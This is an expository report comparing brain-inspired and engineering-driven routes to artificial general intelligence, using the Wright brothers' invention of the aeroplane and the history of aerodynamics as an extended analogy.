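# Brain-inspired and engineering-driven routes to artificial general intelligence, and the analogy with early flight

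## What the disagreement is about and what counts as brain-inspired

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and perform roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Researchers have wanted to build one since the first electronic computers but have never agreed on how. Some start from neuroscience, because the human brain is the only working example of human-level general intelligence. Others use whatever engineering works, whether or not brains contain anything similar. Both sides appeal to the invention of the aeroplane. Engineers point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and their opponents reply that aviation pioneers learned a good deal from watching birds. A flight analogy is any argument that draws a lesson about building intelligent machines from how people built flying ones.

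Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI and started the open-source project OpenCog, offered a more inclusive flight analogy in 2018. Aeroplanes, helicopters, blimps and rockets all fly by different means, so general intelligence may also have several workable designs, some of which would stay closer to biology than others. He cited the work of Demis Hassabis, the neuroscientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, as closely brain-inspired, and OpenCog as a design with looser ties to the brain. He added that there is no mature theory of general intelligence, meaning a body of principles from which engineers could calculate a design's performance and limits before building it. Builders therefore have to discover these by experiment.

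Goertzel makes four claims in that passage, which can be true or false separately: experts disagree about the path to AGI, more than one path would work, the paths differ in how biological they are, and theory is too immature to guide the work. Disagreement among experts doesn't show that several paths would work, since people can disagree about a question that has one right answer. The immaturity of theory, if anything, makes that claim harder to support. Engineers know that helicopters and blimps both fly because people have built both, whereas in 2018 nobody could point to two AGIs of different design, or to a theory that predicted them.

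In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), an online introduction to the field, Wang lists more than a dozen active projects and concludes that they rest on very different theories and techniques. Researchers already disagreed sharply about the brain in 2012, when the journal *Nature* marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. In *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought that modelling brains and computers on each other had led research on both into a dead end. Hassabis, on the opposite side, complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of algorithms.

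### Neural networks, training and the meanings of AGI

Much of the argument turns on one kind of program, the artificial neural network. It consists of many simple units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is an adjustable constant and $y$ is the output, which goes on to other units. People call the units "neurons" and the weights "connections", after the cells and synapses of a nervous system. What the network does depends mostly on its weights, and nobody writes those by hand. A training program shows the network an example, measures the error $E$ in its output, works out how much each weight contributed to that error, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces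 it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. Backpropagation, the standard method for finding all these derivatives in a network with many layers, works backwards from the output. Training repeats the cycle over a huge number of examples.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Engineers then usually train it further, for instance on people's judgements of its answers. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one.

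Whether LLMs are a path to AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of Goertzel's appearance on the London Futurists Podcast, gives the common definition as a machine with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human. Goertzel himself means a machine that can make inferences well beyond what its training data contain. A system that could do nearly every task people do, but failed whenever a task was unlike anything in its training, would do well by the common definition and badly by Goertzel's. According to Wang, some researchers want a system that can solve every computable problem, while his own project aims for one that can at least try any problem it can represent. He also observes that people who consider LLMs the right path typically define AGI by the problems humans can solve.

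These differences bear on Goertzel's list of aircraft. Wang thinks the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. If he is right, some of the "several routes to AGI" lead to different goals, and the success of one would not show that the others could have reached the same goal.

### How old the choice is

The choice between copying the nervous system and writing programs without regard to it is as old as the computer. Brooks and Hassabis both recall that Turing based his 1936 model of computation on a person. In Brooks's more specific account, Turing imagined a clerk doing sums with pencil and paper. He modeled the clerk's actions, not the clerk's brain, as a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

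Seven years later, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts did start from the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) explains how they treated each nerve cell as a logic device that either fires or stays silent, and showed that networks of these devices could carry out simple calculations. They were trying to describe the nervous system, but their model was also the first artificial neural network.

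Turing took up the engineering side of this idea in his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery". He was probably the first person to consider building a computer out of simple neuron-like elements with largely random connections. He called such networks "unorganised machines". Each element had two states, and a central clock kept them all in step. In one type of network, a teacher would change the connections from outside, in imitation of education, until they did something useful. This design borrowed loosely from the brain, but in the same report Turing decided against copying a person in detail. He thought that replacing a human being part by part with machinery would probably succeed but would be too slow to be practical.

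For several decades afterwards, the other approach dominated, with programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, as a logician does in a proof. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) describes how opponents of this approach regrouped in the 1980s under the name "parallel distributed processing". Many were neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, and they suspected that purely symbolic programs were too brittle for the real world. They proposed that thinking emerges from the interaction of many simple units, with learning procedures to adjust the connections between them. They were also among the first to see what backpropagation implied for the study of intelligence.

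This history comes from researchers who were arguing for neuroscience, and it slightly favors their side. But they also note that the symbolic approach drew on human beings, since its supporters believed that human thought consists of manipulating symbols. These supporters based their model on reasoning as people experience and describe it, while their rivals based theirs on nerve cells. Which approach was "brain-inspired" therefore depends on which description of the brain counts.

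### Three levels of description

The usual answer to that problem comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. In the 1970s he argued that we must describe any information-processing machine at three levels to understand it, and he illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level, the computational level, covers what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, and returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level, representation and algorithm, covers the procedure and how the machine represents its inputs and outputs. A register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and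 carry. The bottom level, implementation, is the physical machinery, such as gears in one register and transistors in another.

The three levels constrain each other only loosely. A child who adds from right to left and carries may be following the same procedure as the register, on quite different hardware. Marr also mentioned a working noughts and crosses program that two people had built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. He thought that studying perception by looking only at neurons was like studying bird flight by looking only at feathers, because the shape of feathers and wings makes sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics.

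Judged by these levels, the position that Goertzel offered as his example of close brain inspiration is fairly moderate. Hassabis and colleagues want to learn from the brain at the top two levels, those of its goals and of its algorithms, architectures and representations. The physical mechanisms matter less to them. They distinguish their programme from the Blue Brain Project, which simulated neural tissue in detail, and from the design of chips that imitate nerve cells. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and say that from an engineering point of view only what works matters. Many people who consider themselves opponents of brain-inspired AI could agree with that view of engineering.

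Brooks saw a difficulty that Marr's levels do not remove. Engineers always borrow somebody's model of the brain, and since McCulloch and Pitts many of those models have described the brain as a computer. An engineer who builds a computer based on such a model may be reusing an idea that came from computing. Brooks called these confusions circular and doubted that machines patterned on such models would be enough.

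### A scale of borrowing

In this report, "brain-inspired" describes a design in which some finding about brains shaped a working part of the system. The term is best treated as a matter of degree. "Engineering-driven" describes a design whose parts were chosen because they perform well, whether or not brains have anything like them. A design can be both, since an engineer can take an idea from neuroscience and keep it only because it improved the system's performance.

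Whole brain emulation, the most extreme form of borrowing from the brain, would be a computer model that copies a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Unusually, this approach starts at the bottom level of Marr's scheme, the machinery. If the copy were good enough, it would also reproduce the brain's procedures and goals, even if the builders understood neither.

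The next group of approaches copies the brain's machinery less completely. In a spiking neural network, units send brief pulses at particular moments, as nerve cells do, instead of the continuous numbers used in an ordinary network. Neuromorphic hardware uses chips with a layout modelled on nervous tissue. Blue Brain also belongs in this group because it modelled the circuitry typical of a piece of cortex rather than copying one individual's brain.

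Some designers copy less of the biology, taking a circuit or a learning rule without modelling the cells. The layout of convolutional networks, which recognise images, is based partly on recordings from the visual cortex. Designers who work still further from the biology take a psychological function, such as memory for single events or the ability to attend to one thing at a time, and devise their own mechanism for it. They are borrowing from Marr's top level, because they take the task from the brain and not the way the brain performs it.

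Sometimes engineers borrow only a word. The term "memory" in computing comes from psychology, but the circuits in a memory chip are not based on any finding about how people remember. The least brain-inspired systems borrow nothing. The chess computer Deep Blue evaluated the outcomes of some 200 million moves per second, which no brain does.

The hardest distinction to draw is between designs that borrow a function from the brain and designs that borrow only a name. A workable test is to ask what the designers would have built if they had never heard of the finding about the brain. If they would have built the same thing and called it something else, they borrowed only the name. The test requires evidence of how they arrived at the design. That evidence is often thin, because designers tend to mention the brain in a paper's introduction and then report error rates rather than explain how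 the finding shaped their choices.

The following table places some of the projects Wang lists on this scale, next to his own classification. He sorts projects by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce: the structure of the brain, outward behaviour, the capability to solve hard problems, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality.

| Project | What its designers drew on | Place on the scale | Aim, according to Wang |
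|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Temporal Memory | A model of a layer of cells in the neocortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain | Circuit | Structure |
| LIDA | Psychological and neuroscientific theories of memory, attention and consciousness | Psychological functions | Behaviour |
| ACT-R | Results of psychology experiments | Psychological functions | Behaviour |
| Soar | The range of cognitive abilities that people have | Psychological functions | Function |
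| OpenCog | Cognitive functions, with logic and other computer science to carry them out | Psychological functions, some names | Function |
| ChatGPT | Neural networks, trained at very large scale | In dispute | Behaviour |
| Cyc | At least a million hand-written facts and rules of common sense | Nothing | Capability |
| AIXI | Decision theory and a mathematical theory of prediction | Nothing | Principle |

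The last two columns do not always match. Wang puts LIDA and ChatGPT under the same aim, although LIDA's designers assembled it from theories of the mind and OpenAI describes its model as a milestone in scaling up deep learning. What a project tries to reproduce is a separate question from where its parts came from. Wang would also object to the word "nothing" for AIXI, because he thinks every AGI project takes its inspiration from human intelligence at some level of abstraction, and that AIXI takes only the idea of pursuing a goal as well as possible. But that idea is about minds and does not draw on any discovery about brains.

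### Four hard cases

OpenCog stores knowledge in a large graph of linked items, and several algorithms work on the graph together. One draws uncertain conclusions using a form of probabilistic logic, and another breeds small programs by selection. None of this resembles cortical tissue. But OpenCog also has a mechanism called "attention", which decides which items get processing time. It works like a currency, in that items that have proved useful earn credit, which is spent on processing. The function is therefore taken from psychology, though the mechanism that carries it out comes from economics. This places OpenCog among the systems that borrow psychological functions, which supports Goertzel's own description of it as less brain-inspired. However, the gap between OpenCog and the programme of Hassabis and colleagues is smaller than his contrast suggests, because they also borrow functions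 and both are a long way from copying cells.

The Thousand Brains Project grew out of the work of Jeff Hawkins, whose company Numenta also developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory. Hawkins believes that the neocortex consists of many thousands of nearly identical columns, that each column learns its own models of whole objects, and that the columns in effect vote on what a person is seeing or touching. The project's software likewise uses modules that each learn an object by moving a sensor over it and recording which features lie where, and then pool their guesses. The first versions of these modules store their maps in ordinary data structures and simulate no neurons, so they have little in common with the brain at the level of cells. By Marr's levels the borrowing is still deep, because it determines the architecture and the procedure. Other neuroscientists have not generally accepted Hawkins's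 theory. If it proves wrong about the cortex, the software will still have come from an idea about brains, and it may or may not work.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, uses "brain-like AGI" in yet another sense, to mean a possible future machine that runs on the same main principles as the human brain. On his account, most of the brain, including the cortex, begins life knowing very little and learns from experience, while older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem hold innate machinery that supplies drives and rewards. He does not promote this design, but studies it because somebody may build it and he wants to know beforehand how to make it safe. For that purpose, it does not matter whether the builders learn these principles from neuroscience or find them by trial and error. "Brain-inspired" describes where a design came from, so a machine developed by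 trial and error could be brain-like in Byrnes's sense without being brain-inspired.

An LLM is closer to the reverse. It consists of "neurons" that do descend from those of McCulloch and Pitts, but engineers have since altered nearly everything around the unit, keeping what lowered the prediction error or made better use of the available chips. The most debatable component is called attention. For each position in a text, the network scores the relevance of the other positions it can access, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Attention seems to have begun as a solution to an engineering problem. Translation researchers introduced an early form in 2014 so that a network could look back at the words of the original sentence instead of compressing the sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers.

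Hassabis and colleagues nevertheless count attention in LLMs among the things that neuroscience inspired, alongside networks that examine an image through a series of glimpses. The glimpsing networks have a good claim to that description because, like visual attention in primates, they move from place to place and process one region at a time. Attention in an LLM scores many positions at once, which saves no processing, so "borrowed name" or "loosely borrowed function" describes it better. It seems fair to call the LLM as a whole an engineering-driven design with one old and important part that came from a theory of nerve cells.

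### When people disagree only about the label

Some would reject that verdict because they define "brain-inspired" more broadly. *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Ren and Xia, 2024) divides its subject into systems inspired by the physical structure of the brain and systems inspired by human behaviour. The structural group includes ordinary neural networks as well as spiking ones. The behavioural group includes attention, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) and transfer learning (using what a system learned on one task to do another). An LLM would qualify as brain-inspired in several ways, as would nearly every prominent AI system of recent years.

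An LLM fits both sides of their own comparison between brain-inspired and traditional AI. They describe brain-inspired systems as learning continuously and using energy efficiently, while traditional ones must be retrained to learn anything new and often need a great deal of computing power. An LLM has a neural network, which they put on the brain-inspired side. But in ordinary use its weights stay fixed after training, and it notoriously needs a lot of computing power.

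Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist who wrote in *Nature* alongside Brooks and Hassabis, took a view at the other extreme. He wrote that neural networks have only "a tenuous link to living tissue", and he thought it naive to represent a synapse, which contains hundreds of different proteins, with a single line of code. A Quanta Magazine article has a headline that denies any likeness between AI and brains, but its opening traces AI to two scientists who were describing the nervous system. Both can be true, because AI can descend from work on the nervous system without resembling a brain.

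Ren, Xia and Bray could agree on every detail of a neural network's design and still disagree about whether it is brain-inspired. The meaning of "neuroscience" also varies. Hassabis and colleagues use it for every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it generates, including psychology. Under that definition, neuroscience gets credit for a learning method that began with experiments on animal conditioning, even if nobody examined a brain. Someone who reserves the word for the study of nervous tissue will credit neuroscience with less, given the same facts.

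Hassabis and the founders of Blue Brain, by contrast, share the label "brain-inspired" but would build quite different machines. Bray thought the right answer depended on the purpose. He recommended copper and silicon for making ever more intelligent and dexterous machines, but looking for other materials to reproduce the human brain.

Developers who disagree about design would spend their money differently, whatever they call themselves. In an example from Hassabis and colleagues, an algorithm performs somewhat worse than its developers had hoped, and neuroscientists then find that the same algorithm is central to how the brain works. They advise putting more engineering effort into the algorithm, because the brain's use of it makes success likely. A strictly engineering-driven developer would move on to whatever scored higher.

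## How the aeroplane was invented

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville Wright flew an aeroplane for 12 seconds while his brother Wilbur ran alongside. The Library of Congress' *The Wright Brothers History Takes Wing at the Library* (2023) puts the take-off at 10:35 am and describes the aeroplane and its engine as homemade. By then, inventors had been working on the aeroplane for about a century, drawing on the study of birds, the physics of air and many trials. These three contributed in different proportions to different parts of the aeroplane.

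### From flapping wings to fixed wings

Birds and other flying animals showed that something heavier than air could fly. Wilbur Wright testified in a 1909 lawsuit that people had treated human flight as the standard example of the impossible. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* quotes him explaining that the brothers gradually came to believe it was possible because animals with very different bodies could fly, including insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals.

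Birds were less helpful as a design to copy. Leonardo da Vinci wrote a codex on bird flight in 1505 and designed an ornithopter, a machine with flapping wings, but never built it. In Smithsonian Magazine's *How We Lifted Flight from Bird Evolution* (2020), Peter Jakab, chief curator of the National Air and Space Museum, says trying to imitate flapping was the stumbling block for people who took inspiration from nature. A flapping wing holds the bird up and drives it forward in the same stroke, changing shape and angle as it moves. Nobody before 1900 had the materials, engines or understanding to build such a wing that could carry a person.

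In 1799 George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, engraved a design for a flying machine on a silver disc. A fixed wing held the machine up, paddles pushed it forward and a tail steadied it. On the back of the disc, he split the force of the air on the wing into an upward part, now called lift, and a backward part, now called drag. Because the wing and the paddles did separate jobs, a designer could improve the wing without waiting for a better engine.

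Cayley watched birds closely and took figures from them. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), a letter to the engineer who advised the brothers, Wilbur Wright discussed Cayley's attempt to calculate how much power a crow uses, based on the thrust it could produce. Both men thought the answer too favourable. The idea of a fixed wing could also be seen in nature because, as Flying magazine points out, many birds stay up for long stretches with their wings motionless. But Cayley's diagram of forces came from mechanics, and his figures for lift came from experiment. In 1804 he fixed a flat surface to the end of a long arm, used a falling weight to whirl it round, and measured the lift at different angles.

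### Lilienthal and Langley

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, relied on birds more than any other successful pioneer, and called his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. He studied storks and adopted the curved cross-section of their wings. He then measured the forces of the air on small curved surfaces and found that they lifted far better than flat ones. He published the results as tables that designers could use to work out how large a wing to build.

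In the 1890s Lilienthal tested his ideas by flying gliders himself. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, credited him with some 2,000 glides from hilltops, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet. Lilienthal balanced by swinging his weight beneath the wings, and he died after a fall in 1896. Wilbur thought Lilienthal had probably done more for flight than anyone else, mainly by showing that a person could practise in the air, but the brothers estimated that his glides added up to only about five hours. Imitating birds also misled Lilienthal, who planned to power his machines by flapping the ends of the wings. He built two such machines, and neither flew under power.

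Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, distinguish Lilienthal's school, which began with gliding, from a school that focused mainly on engines. The leading American in the engine school was Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution. He flew unpiloted steam-driven models in 1896, and the United States government then gave him $50,000 to build a full-sized machine. Callander (1989), in *The Critical Twist*, recounts that its wings collapsed in both of its 1903 tests before it was properly airborne. The second test took place only days before the Wrights flew.

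The collapses of Langley's machine don't quite prove that he was wrong to put power before control, though writers often take them as proof. The wings broke before anybody could find out whether a pilot could have controlled the machine. A later attempt to settle the question confused it further. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, a manufacturer whom Orville was then fighting in court over patents, got Langley's machine to make a few short flights. But according to Callander, Curtiss had strengthened the wings, altered their curve, fitted new controls and replaced the engine. Photographs in The Aviation Historian's *Politically Incorrect* document the changes.

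Hiram Maxim's experience is better evidence for the Wrights' view. In the 1890s he spent $100,000 on an 8,000-pound machine that lifted itself off the ground, but he gave up because he could not balance or steer it.

### Control, and what the Wrights took from birds

Wilbur Wright told an audience of Chicago engineers in 1901 that flight involved three difficulties: wings, power, and balancing and steering once in the air. He considered the first two partly solved but thought the third remained, and he compared it to riding a badly behaved horse. He said a person could sit on a fence and study the animal, which was safer, or get on and learn its tricks, which on the whole produced more good riders.

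The Wrights saw a limit to Lilienthal's method of shifting the pilot's weight. The force of a gust tipping the machine sideways grows with wing area and wind speed, but the pilot's weight stays the same and he can move it only so far. They wanted the correcting force to grow with the disturbance, so it had to come from the wind too. If the pilot could set the low wing at a steeper angle to the wind than the high one, the low wing would lift more and the machine would roll level. They did this by twisting the whole wing structure, which they called warping.

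Sources, including the Wrights themselves, disagree about whether the brothers learned this from birds. Smithsonian Education's *Wing Warping* describes Wilbur's interest in the turkey vulture, or buzzard. In his first letter to Chanute, in May 1900 (*Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*), he wrote that buzzards regain their balance after a gust by twisting their wing tips in opposite directions, which makes the bird "an animated windmill". He also gave his observations of birds as one of his reasons for thinking Lilienthal's method inadequate. According to *Flying*, Wilbur said the brothers had discovered the birds' method while watching pigeons.

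Orville later gave a different account. According to Callander, he could think of nothing original that he and Wilbur had learned from watching birds. Orville said that learning the secret of flight from a bird was "a good deal like learning the ...". Once you know the trick, he explained, you notice things that you missed before. Smithsonian Magazine and Callander print slightly different versions of the remark, and neither says when or to whom he made it.

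Wilbur's letter is better evidence of what the brothers were thinking at the time, because he wrote it before their first full-sized glider had flown. Orville spoke after years of lawsuits over who had discovered warping, which may have made him reluctant to credit anyone or anything else. But the letter doesn't contradict Orville outright. By May 1900 the brothers had already tested warping on a kite, so Wilbur could have had the idea first and recognised it in the buzzards afterwards. *An Inkling of an Idea*, an account of the brothers' early work, suggests that Wilbur guessed that birds must have some better means of balance than shifting their weight, but did not find it in *Animal Mechanism*, the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey's book on how animals move.

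The mechanism for twisting the wings came from a cardboard box rather than from birds. A bird twists each wing with its own muscles, but the Wrights needed a light frame that was stiff enough to carry a man and could still twist on command. Wilbur was talking to a customer in their bicycle shop and idly twisting the box from an inner tube when he noticed that pressing on opposite corners tilted one end up and the other down, while the edges stayed straight. The two wings of a biplane, joined by struts and wires, form a similar box. In 1899 the brothers tried the idea on a kite with a five-foot wingspan.

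The brothers then needed several more years of flying to make warping safe. In 1901 they found that the wing with the steeper angle sometimes dropped instead of rising, and that the glider turned the wrong way. The steeper wing met more resistance, slowed down and lost more lift than it had gained. *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider Using Full Scale Wind Tunnel* (Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues, 2002) confirmed the problem with a replica. Simulations based on the measurements showed the glider turning away from the direction in which the pilot rolled it. A fixed vertical fin made the real glider more dangerous. The brothers fixed the problem in 1902 with a movable rudder linked to the warping, and in 1905 they gave the pilot separate control of the two. They could not have got the idea of a vertical rudder from birds, which have none.

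Designers soon replaced wing warping with small hinged panels on the wings because, as Weiss explains in *Science News*, faster and heavier aircraft needed stiff wings. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie had tried such panels by 1904, after reading about the Wrights' gliders and deciding that twisting the wings would weaken the structure.

### The lift equation and the failure of 1901

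The Wrights began with confidence in other people's data. To decide how big a wing to build, they used the standard formula of the time:

$$L = k \times S \times V^2 \times C$$

$L$ is the lift in pounds, $S$ the area of the wings in square feet and $V$ the speed of the air over them in miles per hour. Smeaton's coefficient, $k$, gives the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate of one square foot facing it squarely. The lift coefficient, $C$, is the fraction of that force that a particular wing at a particular angle turns into lift. The brothers took $C$ from Lilienthal's tables. For $k$ they used 0.005, which went back to John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer who worked on windmills. NASA notes that other published values were as low as 0.0027.

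A worked example shows how much depends on $k$. The 1901 glider had about 290 square feet of wing. For a wind of 20 miles an hour and a lift coefficient of 0.5, both chosen only for illustration, the old value gives

$$L = 0.005 \times 290 \times 20^2 \times 0.5 = 290 \text{ lb}$$

The Wrights later concluded from their own flights that $k$ was about 0.0033, which gives

$$L = 0.0033 \times 290 \times 20^2 \times 0.5 = 191 \text{ lb}$$

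The glider and its pilot together weighed about 240 pounds. They would have flown with the first figure but not with the second.

The modern value is 0.00326. NASA derives it from today's formula for drag, $D = \tfrac{1}{2} C_d\,\rho V^2 A$, where $\rho$ is the density of air, $A$ the area and $C_d$ a number that depends on shape. A flat plate has a $C_d$ of about 1.28, and air at sea level has a density of about 0.00237 slugs per cubic foot. At one mile an hour, or 1.467 feet per second, the drag on one square foot of plate is therefore 0.00326 pounds.

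The Wright brothers calculated that their first glider, in 1900, would carry a man in a 21-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted at 3 degrees. It needed a wind of about 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees. The brothers suspected that they had curved the wings too little, so for 1901 they copied the deeper curve on which Lilienthal had based his tables, and nearly doubled the wing area to be safe. They expected the new glider to carry its pilot at 3 degrees in a 17-mile-an-hour wind, but that wind would not hold up even the empty glider. Wilbur put the lift at barely a third of what they had calculated.

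His published figures are good enough to retrace the calculation. He gave the area as 308 square feet, where Kochersberger and colleagues give 285, and the larger number may include the small surface in front that controlled climbing and diving. With $k$ at 0.005 and Lilienthal's coefficient of 0.545 for 3 degrees, the formula gives 243 pounds, almost exactly the weight of the glider and pilot. Wilbur then listed four suspects:

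- The instrument that measured the wind read nearly 15 per cent too high.
- The value of $k$ was at least 20 per cent too large.
- Lilienthal's coefficient was nearly 50 per cent larger than the brothers' own recent tests indicated.
- One wing above another lifted less than the same area in a single wing.

Correcting for the first three possible causes reduces the figure from 243 pounds to about 102. If the double wing reduced it by another fifth, it would fall to a third of the original, so the four causes together could account for the whole shortfall.

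Smeaton's coefficient explains only part of the missing lift, though popular accounts often blame it alone. Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 reduces the predicted lift by a third, but the measured lift was two-thirds below the prediction. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* also says that the new value did not explain all of the difference. *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, another account of the experiments, calls Lilienthal's tables largely correct, and NASA says that they were right for the wings he had used. The Wrights had applied them to wings with a different outline and proportions.

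The deeper curve also made the 1901 glider dive and climb so violently that it took the full power of the front control surface to save it. The brothers had designed that surface on the assumption that the centre of pressure, the point at which the force of the air effectively acts on a wing, keeps moving forward as the wing flattens out towards the wind. They took off the upper wing and flew it by itself as a kite. It pulled upward on its cord in a light wind, but downward in a strong wind, which made it fly at a flatter angle. This showed that as the angle decreased, the centre of pressure moved forward at first and then, at small angles, moved back. The brothers used wires to pull the ribs into a shallower curve, and the glider handled well again.

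### The wind tunnel and the propellers

The Wright brothers now stopped trusting other people's figures. They first mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a horizontal wheel attached to a bicycle, which they rode to create a wind. By Lilienthal's figures, the forces on the wing and the plate should have balanced and left the wheel still, but it turned. This confirmed their suspicion that the figures were wrong but didn't show where the error was, so in the autumn of 1901 they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end.

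The most ingenious part was the balance inside it, made from bits of metal such as hacksaw blades and wire. It compared the lift on a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate in the same wind:

$$C = \frac{L}{k\,S\,V^2} = \frac{\text{lift on the wing}}{\text{force on a flat plate of equal area}}$$

Both forces depend in the same way on the air's speed and density, so these cancel. The brothers could therefore measure $C$ without knowing the exact wind speed or relying on any value of $k$.

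The Wright brothers systematically measured nearly 50 shapes at every 2.5 degrees from zero to 45, about 900 combinations of shape and angle. Benson explains in NASA's account of the tests that they compared models that differed in only one respect, so they could tell what each change did. Long, narrow wings did better than short, broad ones.

The Wright brothers nearly disbelieved their own measurements when these showed more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45. To check, they built a weather vane with two plates set 80 degrees apart, so that each stood at 40 degrees when the vane pointed into the wind. If their tables were right, a slight turn would put more pressure on the plate at the smaller angle. This would push the vane further round until the plates stood at roughly 30 and 50 degrees, which is what happened.

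The Wright brothers' 1902 glider had about the same wing area as their 1901 glider, but its wings were about six and a half times as long as they were deep, compared with about three times before. The brothers made nearly 1,000 glides in it that autumn, several of them over 600 feet. They now based the wing's design almost entirely on their own experiments. Only the general idea of a curved surface still came from birds, and it had reached them through Lilienthal.

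The Wrights had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but as far as they could learn, shipbuilders had only rules of thumb. (William Rankine and William Froude had in fact published theories of the ship's propeller decades earlier.) The brothers had no time for a long series of trials, so they set out to understand the propeller well enough to design it on paper. They treated a propeller blade as a wing that travels in a spiral. Each short piece of blade meets the air at a speed and angle that depend on how fast the machine moves forward and how fast the propeller turns. They could look up the forces on each piece in their wind-tunnel tables and add them up to find the thrust and the power needed. The calculation was difficult because the propeller also sets the air in motion, which changes the angles. The brothers argued for months, and sometimes each ended up holding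 the other's original opinion.

The Wrights' first propellers, designed entirely by calculation, turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved. In modern tests, replicas have reached more than 75 per cent. The Wrights therefore did not invent the aeroplane entirely without theory, because they had a theory of the propeller that could predict a design's performance before it was built. But the theory relied on lift and drag figures from the wind tunnel, and it did not explain why a wing lifts.

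With these propellers and an engine of about 12 horsepower, the brothers made their longest flight of 17 December 1903, covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. The machine was barely controllable, and another two years passed before they could fly circuits for more than half an hour.

### What theory explained, and when

Physicists had equations for the motion of fluids from the 1750s, and a version that included friction from the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a wing. For steady flow without friction, the equations implied that a solid body would meet no drag. An older rule, derived from Newton, treated air as a stream of separate particles and made the force on a flat surface proportional to the square of the sine of its angle to the airflow. This rule underestimated lift so badly that an inventor who believed it would have given up. For a surface at 3 degrees it gives a lift coefficient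 of about 0.003, whereas Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing was 0.545, and even the Wrights' lower measurement was over 100 times the old prediction.

The modern explanation began with Wilhelm Kutta, a German mathematician who wanted to account for Lilienthal's results. In 1902 he calculated the lift on a thin curved wing, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia put the general law into its usual form in 1906:

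$$L' = \rho\, V\, \Gamma$$

$L'$ is the lift per unit of the wing's length. The circulation, $\Gamma$, measures how much faster the air moves over the wing than under it, as if a swirl around the wing had been added to the steady wind. The air has to leave the sharp rear edge smoothly, which fixes the strength of the swirl. Engineers can then calculate a wing section's lift from its shape and angle.

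Frederick Lanchester, an English car maker, had reached a similar picture in the 1890s with little mathematics, and he published it in full in 1907. He also saw that air must curl round the tips of a real wing and trail behind it. In 1904 the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl showed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, which made it possible to calculate the rest of the flow without it. By 1918 he had turned the trailing swirls into a theory of complete wings. In the best case, the drag that a wing incurs by producing lift is

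$$C_{D,i} = \frac{C_L^2}{\pi A}$$

where $C_L$ is the modern lift coefficient and $A$ is the ratio of a wing's length to its depth from front to back. Raising $A$ from 3 to 6.5, roughly what the Wrights did between 1901 and 1902, cuts this drag by more than half for the same lift coefficient. They had found the advantage of long wings in their tunnel some 17 years before anyone could derive it.

The theory began to improve designs during the First World War, mainly in Germany, where Prandtl's laboratory at Göttingen combined it with wind-tunnel tests. Leading British specialists doubted the idea of circulation into the 1920s, and the first English textbook based on it appeared in 1926. By then, Louis Blériot had flown across the Channel, in 1909, and armies had flown tens of thousands of aeroplanes. The designers of these aeroplanes had relied on wind tunnels, tables, test flights and one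 another's successes.

Researchers have traditionally analysed bird flight with aerodynamics developed for fixed-wing aircraft, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *The Mystery of Flight*.

### The other flying machines

Some kinds of flying machine were invented before the aeroplane and others after it. The table lists the main kinds in order of their first successful flight with people aboard, except for rockets, which are placed by their first flights without a crew.

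| Machine | What keeps it up | When it worked | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | Thrust from its own exhaust | Gunpowder rockets by the 13th century; liquid fuel in 1926; a satellite in orbit in 1957 | Reaching space, where there is no air |
| Balloon | A gas lighter than the surrounding air | 1783 | Weather measurement, sport |
| Airship | The same, with engines and steering | Under power in 1852; back to its starting point in 1884 | Staying aloft for long periods at low speed |
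| Aeroplane | Air flowing over fixed wings | 1903; practical by 1905 | Fast, efficient transport |
| Helicopter | Air flowing over rotating wings | Brief hops in 1907; practical from 1936 | Hovering, landing without a runway |
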